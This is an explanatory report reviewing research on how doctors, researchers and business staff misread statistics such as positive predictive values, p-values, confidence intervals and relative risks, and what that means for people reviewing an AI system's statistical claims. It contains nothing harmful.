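Clinical experience made little difference. Two studies found that qualified doctors did no better than medical students, and a third found no effect of age. In another study, on the meaning of a negative result, 29% of newly qualified doctors were accurate but only 15% of more experienced ones. More than half of the participants in that study thought disease was more likely after the negative result than before it. Research experience helped in two studies. In one study that compared professions, midwives were less likely than obstetricians to answer correctly. Each of these findings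 comes from only one to three studies. Whiting and colleagues did not formally rate the studies' quality because no accepted tool exists for this. Still, an employer choosing someone to oversee an AI system's statistics would have more reason to pick a doctor with research experience than the most senior doctor.

### How researchers infer the reasoning

Researchers usually see only a number and have to guess how the person reached it. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation* describes two typical errors: confusing the positive predictive value with the sensitivity, and ignoring the base rate. Both tend to make the answer too high. Someone who confuses the two values copies the sensitivity from the question, while someone who ignores the base rate may weigh the sensitivity against the false-positive rate sensibly, but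 as if illness and health had been equally likely before the test.

In *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015) reanalysed 1,773 answers that 500 people, mostly business students and managers, had given to 19 such problems. If an answer exactly matched the base rate or the sensitivity, they assumed the person had copied it. They classified an answer as Bayesian if it was within one percentage point of the correct value. They allowed the same margin when identifying people who had only multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity, which gives the numerator of Bayes' rule.

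Working out what each kind of reasoning would give in three problems shows how much a single number can reveal:

| Reasoning | Mammogram problem | 1-in-1,000 problem, sensitivity 100% | Claim A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7.8% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Copies the sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes the false-positive rate for the share of positives that are false | 90.4% | 95% | 90% |
| Ignores the base rate | 89.3% | 95.2% | 90% |
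| Multiplies base rate by sensitivity and stops | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The most common answer to the 1-in-1,000 problem, 95%, is therefore not the sensitivity. It could come from reversing the false-positive rate or from ignoring the base rate, and the answer doesn't show which. Eddy's problem does allow these errors to be distinguished, and the answers he received, around 75%, are closer to the sensitivity of 79.2% than to any other figure a respondent was likely to calculate. Under the exact-match rule, however, an answer of 75% would not count as copying the sensitivity. In claim A, all three errors lead to 90%, so a teacher could not tell from that answer which mistake to correct.

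Varying the figures and checking how people's answers change gives better evidence. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, did this with 28 radiologists, who each estimated the chance of cancer in 20 cases. For each case they saw the base rate, two accuracy figures (including sensitivity) for a hypothetical computer program that reads mammograms, and the program's result, but no images. Their estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and individual errors ranged from 42 points too low to 100 too high. Changes in the base rate had no statistically significant effect on the estimates, but neither ignoring the base rate nor giving the sensitivity as the answer fully explained the pattern.

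Experts have some difficulty even when no calculation is needed. If a test has a sensitivity of 100%, no ill person can test negative, so the chance of disease after a negative result is zero. The radiologists gave estimates above zero for such tests. Morgan and colleagues also asked their practitioners about a negative result, and the median answer was 5%.

### How the question and the scoring change the result

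Galloway's own survey gave pathologists nearly the same figures as Eddy's problem in a different setting. In the problem, a pathologist is 99% sure that a patient has tumour A and thinks there is a 1% chance of tumour B. An antibody stains 80% of B tumours and 10% of A tumours, and it has stained this one. The stain raises the chance of tumour B to 7.5%. Consultants, trainees, other doctors and medical students all gave a median answer of 10%.

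Judged by the median, these groups did well. But the consultants' mean answer was 29.7%, because a cluster of them put the chance at 90% or more. An answer of 10% counts as correct if answers can be off by up to a factor of two, but not if they must be within one percentage point. About 29% of the consultants were within a factor of two, while 38% gave at least double the correct figure and 33% gave half of it or less. The factor-of-two rule seems fairer here because Galloway wanted an intuitive estimate rather than a calculation. Only 43 of the 82 consultants who took the survey answered this question, and those who skipped it may have been less comfortable with probabilities.

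A fixed margin also makes answers hard to classify when the correct answer is small. In the 1-in-1,000 problem, an answer of 1% is within one percentage point of the correct answer, 1.96%, but also of 0.1%, which is what people get if they multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and stop. It would therefore count as both correct reasoning and an unfinished calculation.

Offering a choice of answers can make people look more knowledgeable. In the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, between 76% and 88% of doctors picked the right definition of sensitivity, but most of the doctors had a list to choose from. In a study of general practitioners, 13 of 50 said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but only one of those 13 could define any of the three terms when interviewed. Guessing among four options would produce 25% correct answers, slightly more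 than the 23% that Manrai and colleagues found with an open question.

The 1978 wording is itself flawed because it leaves out the test's sensitivity, so strictly speaking the problem has no single answer. The chance of disease would be 1.6% with a sensitivity of 80%, and 1.96%, the highest possible value, with a sensitivity of 100%. A respondent could fairly object to the question or answer 1%, but the omission does not justify an answer of 95%.

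The ambiguity of the phrase "false-positive rate" is a better excuse for the error. Someone who took it to mean that 5% of positive results are false would be right to conclude that the other 95% are true. Morgan and colleagues used a version that gives the specificity instead, which removes this ambiguity for anyone who knows the term. The median answer to that version was still 95%, so neither flaw in the 1978 question is likely to be the main reason for the error.

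Details that don't change the calculation can still affect how many people get it right. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage cite an experiment in which mentioning a cause of false positives, a benign cyst, raised the share of correct answers from about 25% to about 45%, although the false-positive rate stayed the same. Restating the figures as natural frequencies also helps. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, objects to treating such errors as fixed flaws of the mind, comparable to optical illusions, and argues that experts can learn to avoid them if taught with suitable numbers or pictures. If he is right, doctors' low scores reflect the use of percentages and the training they have had, and better teaching could raise them.

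### Does a written puzzle predict conduct at work?

At work, a doctor usually has to supply the base rate. Morgan and colleagues described four patients and asked for the probability of disease before a test and after a positive result. They compared the median answers with ranges drawn from published research.

| Suspected condition | Before the test: answer (evidence) | After a positive test: answer (evidence) | Would treat after a positive test |
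|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 99.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | – |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 78.1% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 71.1% |

The researchers divided each practitioner's estimated odds of disease after the test by their estimated odds before it, to separate a bad starting estimate from a misreading of the test. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the practitioner treated the test as evidence. A practitioner who raises the estimated probability of pneumonia from 80% to 95% moves from odds of 4 to odds of 19, a ratio of 4.75. The published evidence supports a ratio of about 2.6.

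For the urine culture, the practitioners' median ratio was 9, which matches the evidence. A ratio of 9 raises a 1% chance of infection to about 8%, and a 20% chance to about 69%. On this measure, the practitioners read the test correctly and went wrong mainly because their starting estimates were too high. Morgan and colleagues warn that the agreement may be partly an artefact, since a person who starts with a high estimate has little room to raise it. Either way, researchers cannot detect a bad starting estimate with a word problem that supplies the base rate. If an AI system's claim leaves out the base rate, an overseer with a bad starting estimate cannot correct the omission.

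The treatment answers suggest that overestimates could affect patients, but nobody observed these practitioners at work. One of them objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Branch and colleagues point out that radiologists have to decide whether to call a patient back for more tests, but do not have to name a probability. A doctor who wrongly believes that a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer will order further tests, as will one who knows the chance is 8%. The mistaken belief does more harm when the doctor tells the patient what the result means, or starts treatment without a second test.

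The error may barely show when the disease is common. Ataç and colleagues asked family physicians about a patient with suspected COVID-19, whose chance of infection, based on the evidence, was 45–56% before the test and about 95% after a positive result. The physicians' median answer for the chance after a positive result was 99%. The same physicians put the chance of cervical cancer after a positive smear test at 50%, when the evidence-based figure was 0.14%. A doctor who mostly sees patients likely to be ill could follow the wrong rule for years without seeing an outcome that contradicts it.

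### What this implies for reviewing claim A

An overseer who checks claim A by working out the answer will catch the error only if that answer differs from the AI system's. A doctor who confuses sensitivity with positive predictive value gets 90%, the same answer as the AI system, and so has no independent reason to reject the claim. The agreement may even make the doctor more confident. This is an inference from these studies of problem solving, which did not test error detection. It could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, because solving a problem and noticing a wrong statement are separate tasks.

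If the inference holds, adding reviewers may not help. Suppose only people who can solve the problem reject claim A, and 23% can, as in the sample that Manrai and colleagues tested. A single reviewer would then reject the claim 23% of the time. Three randomly chosen reviewers voting by majority would reject it only 13% of the time, because at least two would have to know the answer. If one objection were enough to send the claim to a statistician, it would be sent 54% of the time.

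## How often do experts misread relative risks, p-values and effect sizes?

Doctors solving word problems about medical tests have to produce a number, whereas experts in studies of p-values more often judge whether a given statement about a result is true. The second task is closer to what someone checking an AI system's report does. However, the experts know they are supposed to judge each statement, and in the best-known studies every statement is false.

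### Six false statements about p = 0.01

The most widely used list comes from a 1986 book by Michael Oakes, who gave it to 70 academic psychologists in Britain. He asked them to imagine an experiment in which a treated group and a control group performed differently on a task, with a p-value of 0.01, and to mark six statements about it as true or false. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, gave the same list to psychologists and students in Germany. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) compares the two sets of results. The table gives the percentage of each group who wrongly marked a statement as true.

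| Statement | German students (44) | German academics not teaching statistics (39) | German statistics teachers (30) | British academics (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. You have absolutely disproved "no difference" | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 2. You have found the probability that there is no difference | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| 3. You have absolutely proved that there is a difference | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
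| 4. You can deduce the probability that there is a difference | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 5. If you reject "no difference", you know the probability that you are wrong | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| 6. If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |

Few experts thought that a p-value proves anything with certainty, but most accepted statement 5. Rejecting "no difference" is a mistake only if there really is no difference, so, as Gigerenzer and colleagues point out, statement 5 makes essentially the same claim as statement 2. Yet only 17% of the statistics teachers accepted statement 2, while 73% accepted statement 5. Some may have taken statement 5 to mean how often the test rejects "no difference" when it is true, which a significance threshold does control. Others may have learned to recognise the textbook wording of the error without understanding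 the error itself. An AI system can phrase the same mistake in many ways, so knowing only the textbook wording would give an overseer little protection.

Gigerenzer and colleagues use HIV screening to show how far wrong statement 5 can be. Among people in no known risk group, about 1 in 10,000 is infected. The test detects 99.9% of infections and gives a false positive for 1 in 10,000 uninfected people. If the tested hypothesis is "this person is not infected", a positive result has a p-value of 0.0001. But testing 10,000 people will produce about one true positive and one false positive, so someone who rejects the hypothesis after a positive result will be wrong about half the time, a rate 5,000 times the p-value.

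Statement 6 is wrong by a smaller amount. A p-value of 0.01 means that the observed difference is about 2.58 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate varies between samples). If the true difference is exactly that large, the results of repeat experiments will vary around 2.58 and exceed 1.96, the threshold for significance, about 73% of the time. If the true difference is smaller, repeats will be significant less often.

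The usual summary of these studies is the share of people who accepted at least one false statement, which was 97% for the British academics, 100% for the German students, 90% for the German academics who did not teach statistics and 80% for those who did. People look worse on this measure when the list of statements is longer. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time has a 47% chance of making at least one mistake in six (1 − 0.9⁶). The statistics teachers accepted 1.9 of the six statements on average, so they judged about two-thirds of them correctly.

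A list of false statements cannot show whether people would also reject a true one. Oakes tested this by adding the correct interpretation to his list. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) report in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that people then accepted about two false statements on average, but accepted the correct one only about 11% of the time. If the list still had six false statements, the psychologists rejected the correct statement more often than the false ones: the hit rate (the share of wrong claims a reviewer flags) was about 67%, and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct claims a reviewer flags) was about 89%.

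No profession has done well in later repeats of Oakes's test. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that more than 4,000 people have answered all or part of his list or a similar one by Falk and Greenbaum. In one of these studies, from Sweden, participants were asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it shows how probable the hypothesis is. Only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists and 10.7% of medical doctoral students answered both questions correctly.

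The list contains a mistake. It describes "20 subjects in each sample" but reports 18 degrees of freedom. Two independent groups of 20 have 38 degrees of freedom, the total number of people minus two. The six statements are false either way, but an overseer ought to question an inconsistency like this in an AI system's report, and a form with two boxes per statement has no space for that.

### Confidence intervals

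Many statisticians recommend reporting confidence intervals alongside or instead of p-values. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, and the 95% describes the method that produced it. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

Hoekstra and colleagues wrote six statements, again all false, interpreting a professor's 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They surveyed psychologists at three Dutch universities, master's students, and first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference. The table gives the percentage who accepted each statement.

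| Statement | First-year students (442) | Master's students (34) | Researchers (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| 2. The probability that the true mean equals 0 is below 5% | 55 | 44 | 47 |
| 3. The hypothesis that the true mean equals 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| 4. The true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58 | 50 | 59 |
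| 5. We can be 95% confident that the range from 0.1 to 0.4 contains the true mean | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| 6. If we repeated the experiment over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66 | 79 | 58 |

The researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six statements, and the first-year students accepted 3.51. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would accept three on average. Only three researchers (3%) rejected all six, which would happen 1.6% of the time with coin tosses. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

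### Are the "false" statements really false?

Miller and Ulrich objected that some of these statements are wrong only if "probability" means a long-run frequency. Under that definition, a particular interval either contains the true mean or does not, so it is wrong to say there is a 95% probability that it does. But a respondent might have used the word more loosely. If 95% of such intervals contain the true mean, and there is no other basis for judging this one, it seems natural to be 95% confident in it.

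The original authors replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), arguing mainly that a single interval belongs to many groups of intervals with different success rates. Suppose a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 comes from ten people whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.21, and a reliable source then puts the population's standard deviation at 0.15. The sample has overstated the spread by a factor of 1.4, so the interval is unusually wide, and intervals that wide contain the true mean 99.8% of the time. If the sample had understated the spread by 30%, the figure would be about 89%. The method as a whole is still right 95% of the time. The definition of a confidence interval does not determine which of these percentages should apply to a particular interval.

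The argument is sound, but an overseer can usually ignore it. As Hoekstra and colleagues acknowledge, a confidence interval can match the range from a Bayesian analysis (one that starts from a prior probability and updates it). A person who reads the interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value will then make the same decisions as someone who uses the correct definition. That reading is risky when prior evidence is strong, as in the HIV example, where almost everyone tested is uninfected.

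Morey and colleagues also checked whether people had used the alternative reading, which would lead them to accept statements 1 to 5 and reject statement 6. Statement 6 makes no sense on any reading, because the true mean doesn't change from one experiment to the next. Only 7 of the 151 master's students and researchers answered this way, and 63% accepted statement 6. The answers were also inconsistent. Statement 4 (there is a 95% probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4) implies statement 1 (there is at least a 95% probability that it is above 0), but only 51% of those who accepted statement 4 also accepted statement 1.

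Guessing would also produce that 51%. In the second critique, *The Interpretation of Scholars’ Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) argue that people who know nothing about confidence intervals but have to answer every question will accept some statements by chance, and their ignorance is then recorded as misunderstanding. They add that statement 3, which the researchers accepted most often by a wide margin, is defensible for a reason unrelated to confidence intervals, because a true mean is almost never exactly zero.

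To test their argument, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana gave 313 first-year students and 158 master's students in Madrid the six statements plus two they consider correct, one of which was that the data are compatible with a true mean between 0.1 and 0.4. The first-year students accepted both kinds of statement equally often, while the master's students accepted the correct ones somewhat more often. Afterwards, 144 of the master's students indicated which of the eight statements, if any, they would rather have left unanswered. Eighteen marked all eight, and only 15 marked none.

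Among the answers that remained after these were removed, the share of acceptances was higher, for false statements as well as correct ones. It should have been lower for false statements if guessing had inflated the error rate. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana suggest that knowledgeable students had found a correct meaning in the ambiguous statements, but the data also fit the simpler explanation that students accepted false statements with confidence. It is also not settled that both added statements are correct. One of them gives a 95% probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* rejects it for the same reason that Hoekstra and colleagues reject statement 4. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana tested no researchers, so their study does not show how many of the Dutch researchers were guessing.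 Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) still described all six statements as incorrect.

The criticism weakens the evidence on confidence intervals more than the evidence on p-values. Apart from statement 3, each statement about the interval was accepted by between 38% and 59% of the Dutch researchers, roughly what we would expect if they were guessing. Guessing cannot explain why 86% of the British academics accepted Oakes's statement 5 and only 1% accepted statement 1, so they had definite beliefs, some of which were wrong. Statement 4 is more open to dispute. McShane and colleagues calculate the probability that a drug is better from its p-value, assuming nothing else is known about the drug, and someone who made a similar assumption might have accepted statement 4. That person should also have accepted statement 2, since the two probabilities add up to 100%, but 66% of the British academics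 accepted statement 4 and only 36% accepted statement 2.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* summarises two studies in which Cumming and colleagues surveyed about 740 people from psychology, behavioural science and medicine. Many believed that if researchers repeat a study, the new average has a 95% chance of falling inside the original 95% confidence interval. The true figure is about 83%. Both averages vary by chance, so the gap between them varies √2 times as much as either does alone. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 1.39 standard deviations of the gap (1.96 ÷ √2), and about 83% of the bell curve lies within 1.39 standard deviations of its centre. Researchers can check this figure by simulation, so the belief is mistaken whichever meaning of "probability" they use.

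Experts accept about half of the false sentences about confidence intervals whether they misunderstand them or are guessing, so the difference hardly matters to an overseer. It matters more to an employer, because someone who knows they are guessing may ask a statistician for help, and a confident person probably won't.

### The same difference on either side of 0.05

In 2016 and 2017, McShane and Gal gave researchers short descriptions of trials that differed only in the p-value, to test whether it changed how they read the results. The researchers' answers depended on whether the p-value was above or below the threshold for statistical significance. McShane and colleagues later put the same questions to AI models and found the same effect.

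Researchers in medicine, epidemiology, psychology, business and economics read descriptions of studies, including a trial in which patients in group A lived longer on average than those in group B. They had to choose the most accurate summary from four sentences, and were much more likely to choose correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, even when every option referred only to the people who took part. McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, found that statisticians also "tend to interpret evidence dichotomously" around 0.05, though McShane and colleagues describe the effect as somewhat weaker in this group.

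The p-values used with human participants were 0.01, 0.025, 0.075, 0.125, 0.175 and either 0.26 or 0.27, depending on the question. The tests of AI models included values just below and just above the 0.05 threshold (0.049 and 0.051), but the human tests did not, so the human data place the shift only somewhere between 0.025 and 0.075. By the reasoning of McShane and colleagues, the probability that the better-looking drug really is better falls from 98.75% to 96.25% between those two values. This change is too small to justify a very different answer, so the conclusion holds even if the exact location of the shift is uncertain. An older and much smaller study, with 18 participants, suggested that earlier research had overstated the jump in confidence near 0.05.

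*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* objects to the question about survival. Because the patients were randomly assigned to groups, a researcher might have read "group A lived longer" as a claim that the treatment lengthened their lives. The p-value does bear on that claim, even for the patients in the trial. But the sentence mentions only the averages, which are printed in the description, and few respondents, when asked, mentioned the kind of statistical test that this defence of their answers relies on. If the p-value did bear on the answer, people's confidence should also fall gradually as it rises, without a sudden change near 0.05.

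Choosing a summary from four finished sentences is closer to reviewing an AI system's text than solving a word problem is. If a report gave p = 0.075, someone with the habit that McShane and Gal describe would object to the accurate sentence "patients in group A lived longer on average" (a false alarm) and might accept "there was no difference between the groups" (a miss).

The researchers did better when they had to recommend a drug. When the p-value was above 0.05, they chose the drug that had performed better much more often than they predicted that it would give a new patient a better chance of recovery. An overseer might therefore get more sensible answers by asking which option to choose than by asking whether an effect exists.

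How results are presented also affects how well people interpret them. When Fidler gave Australian students results that were not significant, 39% concluded that there was no effect if they saw a significance test, compared with 13% if they saw a confidence interval. Coulson and colleagues described two trials with similar results, only one of them significant, to 330 published researchers. Among those who saw confidence intervals, 94.7% of the researchers who did not mention significance correctly said that the results were similar, compared with 40.0% of those who used the intervals to judge significance. Confidence intervals help only if readers don't use them as significance tests. In another experiment, with 66 doctoral students, the jump in confidence near the significance threshold was more common with confidence intervals than with p-values.

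### How large the effect is, and for whom

A statistically significant result may be too small to matter, and in a large enough trial even the 1-in-1,000 benefit behind claim B would be significant. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that in one survey, about 32.5% of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed statistical significance guarantees clinical significance, meaning a benefit that matters to patients. In another, 35.2% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a significant result implies an important effect.

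In another survey, of 472 Spanish academic psychologists, 30.3% of those who could name a measure of effect size made this error, compared with 54.4% of those who could not. An employer choosing an overseer could quickly screen candidates by asking them to name such a measure, although many people who make the mistake would still pass.

The wording of such surveys affects the results. Educational researchers in one survey had to say whether p < 0.05 "is one indication that the results are important". They could reasonably agree, since an effect that is probably real is more likely to be important than one that may not exist. Agreement is harder to defend in the pharmacists' survey, which used the word "guarantees".

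Claim B, "the drug cuts the risk by 50%", has a different problem, because it is true but doesn't give the starting risk. Gigerenzer describes the same omission in letters and leaflets inviting women to breast screening, which often say that early detection reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20%. Over ten years, screening lowers those deaths from about 5 in 1,000 women to about 4, which is a relative reduction of 20% but an absolute reduction of 1 in 1,000. Some materials round the 20% up to 30%, which makes the statement wrong as well as incomplete.

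To test whether experts misread relative reductions, a researcher can give one group the relative reduction (20%) and another the absolute reduction (1 in 1,000), then compare how beneficial each group thinks screening is. The groups may give different answers because they have different information, not because either misread its figure. If the first group isn't told the starting risk, it can't tell from the 20% whether screening benefits 1 woman in 1,000 or 1 in 100. To show clearly that experts misread the figure, the researcher would have to give both groups the starting risk or ask them how many women in 1,000 benefit.

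Gigerenzer makes a related argument about a well-known experiment in which a doctor tells patients either that 90% are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead. Many psychologists consider it irrational to respond differently to the two statements. Gigerenzer points out that neither gives the survival rate without the operation, so patients have to guess it, and the doctor's choice of words may be a clue. He cites a review of 40 such studies, in which people were more willing to have surgery after hearing the survival figure. The review found no such effect for medication or vaccination, or when the decisions were real. These studies compare survival with mortality, not relative with absolute risk, so they provide little evidence about how often doctors misread a claim like B. But they show that people can have a sensible reason to change their answers when information is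 missing.

Readers can also mistake a precise average for a prediction about individuals. In an example that Morey and colleagues use, the average improvement among ten participants is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.21 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Although the whole interval is above zero, about 12% of people would score below zero if individual scores follow a bell curve with that average and spread. With 1,000 participants, the interval would shrink to about 0.24 to 0.26, but the share of people below zero would still be about 12%, because a larger study makes the average more certain without making individuals more alike. An AI system that reports the narrower interval as "patients can expect an improvement of 0.24 to 0.26" is therefore making a false statement, even though the figures are correct.

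Hoekstra and colleagues cite a study by Fidler in which students misread a confidence interval in more than half of cases, for example as the range of observed scores or as a range of plausible values for the sample average. Because the participants were students, the study does not show how often experts make these mistakes.

### Errors that passed expert review

Unlike questionnaires, published articles show what researchers write when nobody is testing them, and what reviewers and editors let through. Hoekstra and three colleagues examined a sample of articles in 2006. They report that more than half wrongly treated a non-significant outcome as proof that there was no effect, and about 20% treated a significant outcome as absolute proof that an effect exists.

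Those figures differ from the answers to Oakes's list, where only 1% to 15% of the academics said that a significant result absolutely proves or disproves a hypothesis. Part of the gap may come from differences in samples and wording. But we would also expect a gap if experts can reject a claim of certainty when it stands alone on a questionnaire, yet don't notice when they make the same claim in an article. If so, true-or-false lists overestimate how well experts would review an AI system's report.

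Some of the published errors are in the research on statistical errors. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* lists studies whose answer keys were wrong:

- One study of medical residents gave a relative risk with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.45. It marked as correct the statement that there is "a 95% likelihood" that the true relative risk falls in that range.
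- Two studies of academic psychologists marked as correct the statement that p = 0.001 makes it possible to conclude "that the differences are not due to chance".
- A survey in Saudi Arabia asked what a p-value means and offered three definitions, all of them wrong.

The first answer is defensible under Miller and Ulrich's looser reading of probability and was probably the best of the four options. The other two are harder to excuse. A respondent who understood p-values would have lost a mark for rejecting the statement about chance. Specialists in statistical misunderstandings wrote these sentences, and other experts could have corrected them before publication.

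García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found a subtler case in the paper by Miller and Ulrich, who wrote that both students and researchers "endorsed more than half of these statements as true". The averages were between 3.24 and 3.51 out of six, so the sentence is correct for the average respondent. Taken literally, it means that every respondent accepted at least four statements, which is false. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana call this an excusable slip and use it to argue that a poorly worded sentence is weak evidence of the beliefs of its author or of anyone who let it pass. An overseer who finds the same sentence in an AI system's report can correct it by adding "on average", without working out what the system understood.

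## Can non-experts find errors in an AI's statistical analysis?

Unlike someone filling in a questionnaire, a person reading an AI system's report has to find the wrong sentences unprompted, often without statistical training. A few experiments have tested people on a similar task. Their findings depend on how the researchers scored the reviewers.

### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims, 20 of which are wrong. A reviewer flags 60% of the wrong claims (the hit rate) and 20% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate).

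| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Only 12 of the 28 flags, or 43%, are justified. The calculation is the same as for claim A, with a flag in place of a positive test result and the share of wrong claims as the base rate. If only 5 of the 100 claims are wrong, the reviewer flags 3 of them along with 19 correct ones, so 3 of 22 flags, or 14%, are justified. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but a larger share of the flags is mistaken in the second because the AI system makes fewer errors.

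Whether a reviewer is useful depends on what happens to the claims they flag. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong claims and 20% of correct ones. If every claim is a yes/no statement, such as "the drug prevents strokes", the reviewer could replace each flagged claim with its opposite. When 20 of 100 claims are wrong, this corrects 12 claims but makes 16 correct ones wrong, so 76% end up right, compared with 80% if the reviewer accepts every claim. When 5 are wrong, 79% end up right, compared with 95%. Reversing flagged claims helps only if more of them are wrong than correct, which for this reviewer requires more than a quarter of all claims to be wrong.

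The same flags are useful if they go to a statistician. If the statistician is always right, checking the 28 flagged claims would correct 12 errors and raise accuracy from 80% to 92%. Checking 28 claims at random would correct only five or six. Most statistical claims need this second check anyway, because rejecting a wrong figure does not supply the right one.

A study that counts only the errors people find can't distinguish skilled reviewers from those who criticise claims whether or not they are wrong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six AI models asked to review statistical claims criticised all the valid ones, so the researchers had to check whether each criticism identified the actual flaw.

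Reviewers can also raise their hit rate by objecting more readily. Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each claim and flags the claim when that level passes a threshold. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct claims and one for wrong claims, a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate mean that the curves' centres are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold changes both rates without changing how well the reviewer can tell correct claims from wrong ones.

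| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy after reversing flags, 20 wrong | Accuracy after reversing flags, 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 29% | 5% | 82% | 92% |
| As in the example | 60% | 20% | 76% | 79% |
| Quick to object | 86% | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| Deference | 0% | 0% | 80% | 95% |

The reviewer who is quick to object would win a contest to find the most errors, but makes the worst decisions in both cases.

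### Right verdict, wrong reason

A reviewer may reject a wrong claim without knowing what is wrong with it. To test for this, researchers need texts in which experts have already located the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Each contains questions with long worked solutions that experts have marked as correct or flawed, usually with a note locating or describing the error. Researchers can then score a reviewer's verdict and explanation separately.

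The gap between these scores can be large. One dataset has 222 usable solutions to medical exam questions, all written by language models, and 160 are flawed. A clinician working alone correctly described the error in only 34% of the flawed solutions. The clinician's verdicts scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of accepted solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that were accepted. Accepting all 222 solutions would have scored somewhat lower, at 0.44. Recchia and colleagues point out that several clinicians together might have done better.

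In the programming dataset, reviewers read arguments about whether a program worked. Expert programmers gave the agreed explanation of a bad argument's flaw 60% of the time, but 26% of the time when the argument had reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Some of this may reflect real disagreement about the main fault. But it suggests that an AI system's report with a correct conclusion and faulty working, like some of the answers to the cat puzzle, will be especially hard to review.

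None of these datasets focuses on statistical claims, and the people tested were experts in the text's subject. The datasets are therefore more useful as a model for scoring than as evidence about managers who review statistics.

### Business staff reviewing a sales analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people much more like the hospital manager could find errors. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, and none had worked in programming or data science. Llama 3.1 70B analysed 27 weeks of data for an imaginary television company and answered eight questions, such as how discounts affect sales. The participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results, without the code, and listed any shortcomings.

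The conditions favoured detection. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI system often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before they criticised it. They received $8, and the three who did best earned another $6. Every task had at least one flaw, and the flaws came from the model's own choices and were not planted by Virk and Liu.

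One question was how much sales would rise if the company set the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI system tested only one price, $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. They could do this by comparing the range in the question with the single price in the answer, which required no statistics.

No participant named the factors that the AI system should have added when it looked for variables that predict sales. Most also missed that the system ignored the season when it explained sudden peaks in sales, although people who work in marketing know that holidays matter. Virk and Liu observed that participants objected more often to something wrong in the text than to something missing from it. Such readers would find it hard to question Claim B, which leaves out the starting risk.

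One flaw on the list is debatable. The AI system had to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales "within reasonable ranges", and it kept each factor within the range seen in the past. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company can obviously spend more on advertising than it ever has, and they were struck that every participant missed it. But a model fitted to past data is unreliable at spending levels the company has never tried, so a statistician might have made the same choice. The participants' failure to mention this flaw is therefore weak evidence that they cannot review an analysis.

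Another task shows how a technical number can discourage questions. The AI system compared two forecasting models and preferred the one with a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. This is the average of the squared forecasting errors. Its square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in the units used for sales, but a reader would still need the average weekly sales to know whether that is good. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiency in the method. A chief marketing officer gave a more useful response that required no knowledge of squared errors, complaining that no data or illustration backed up the results.

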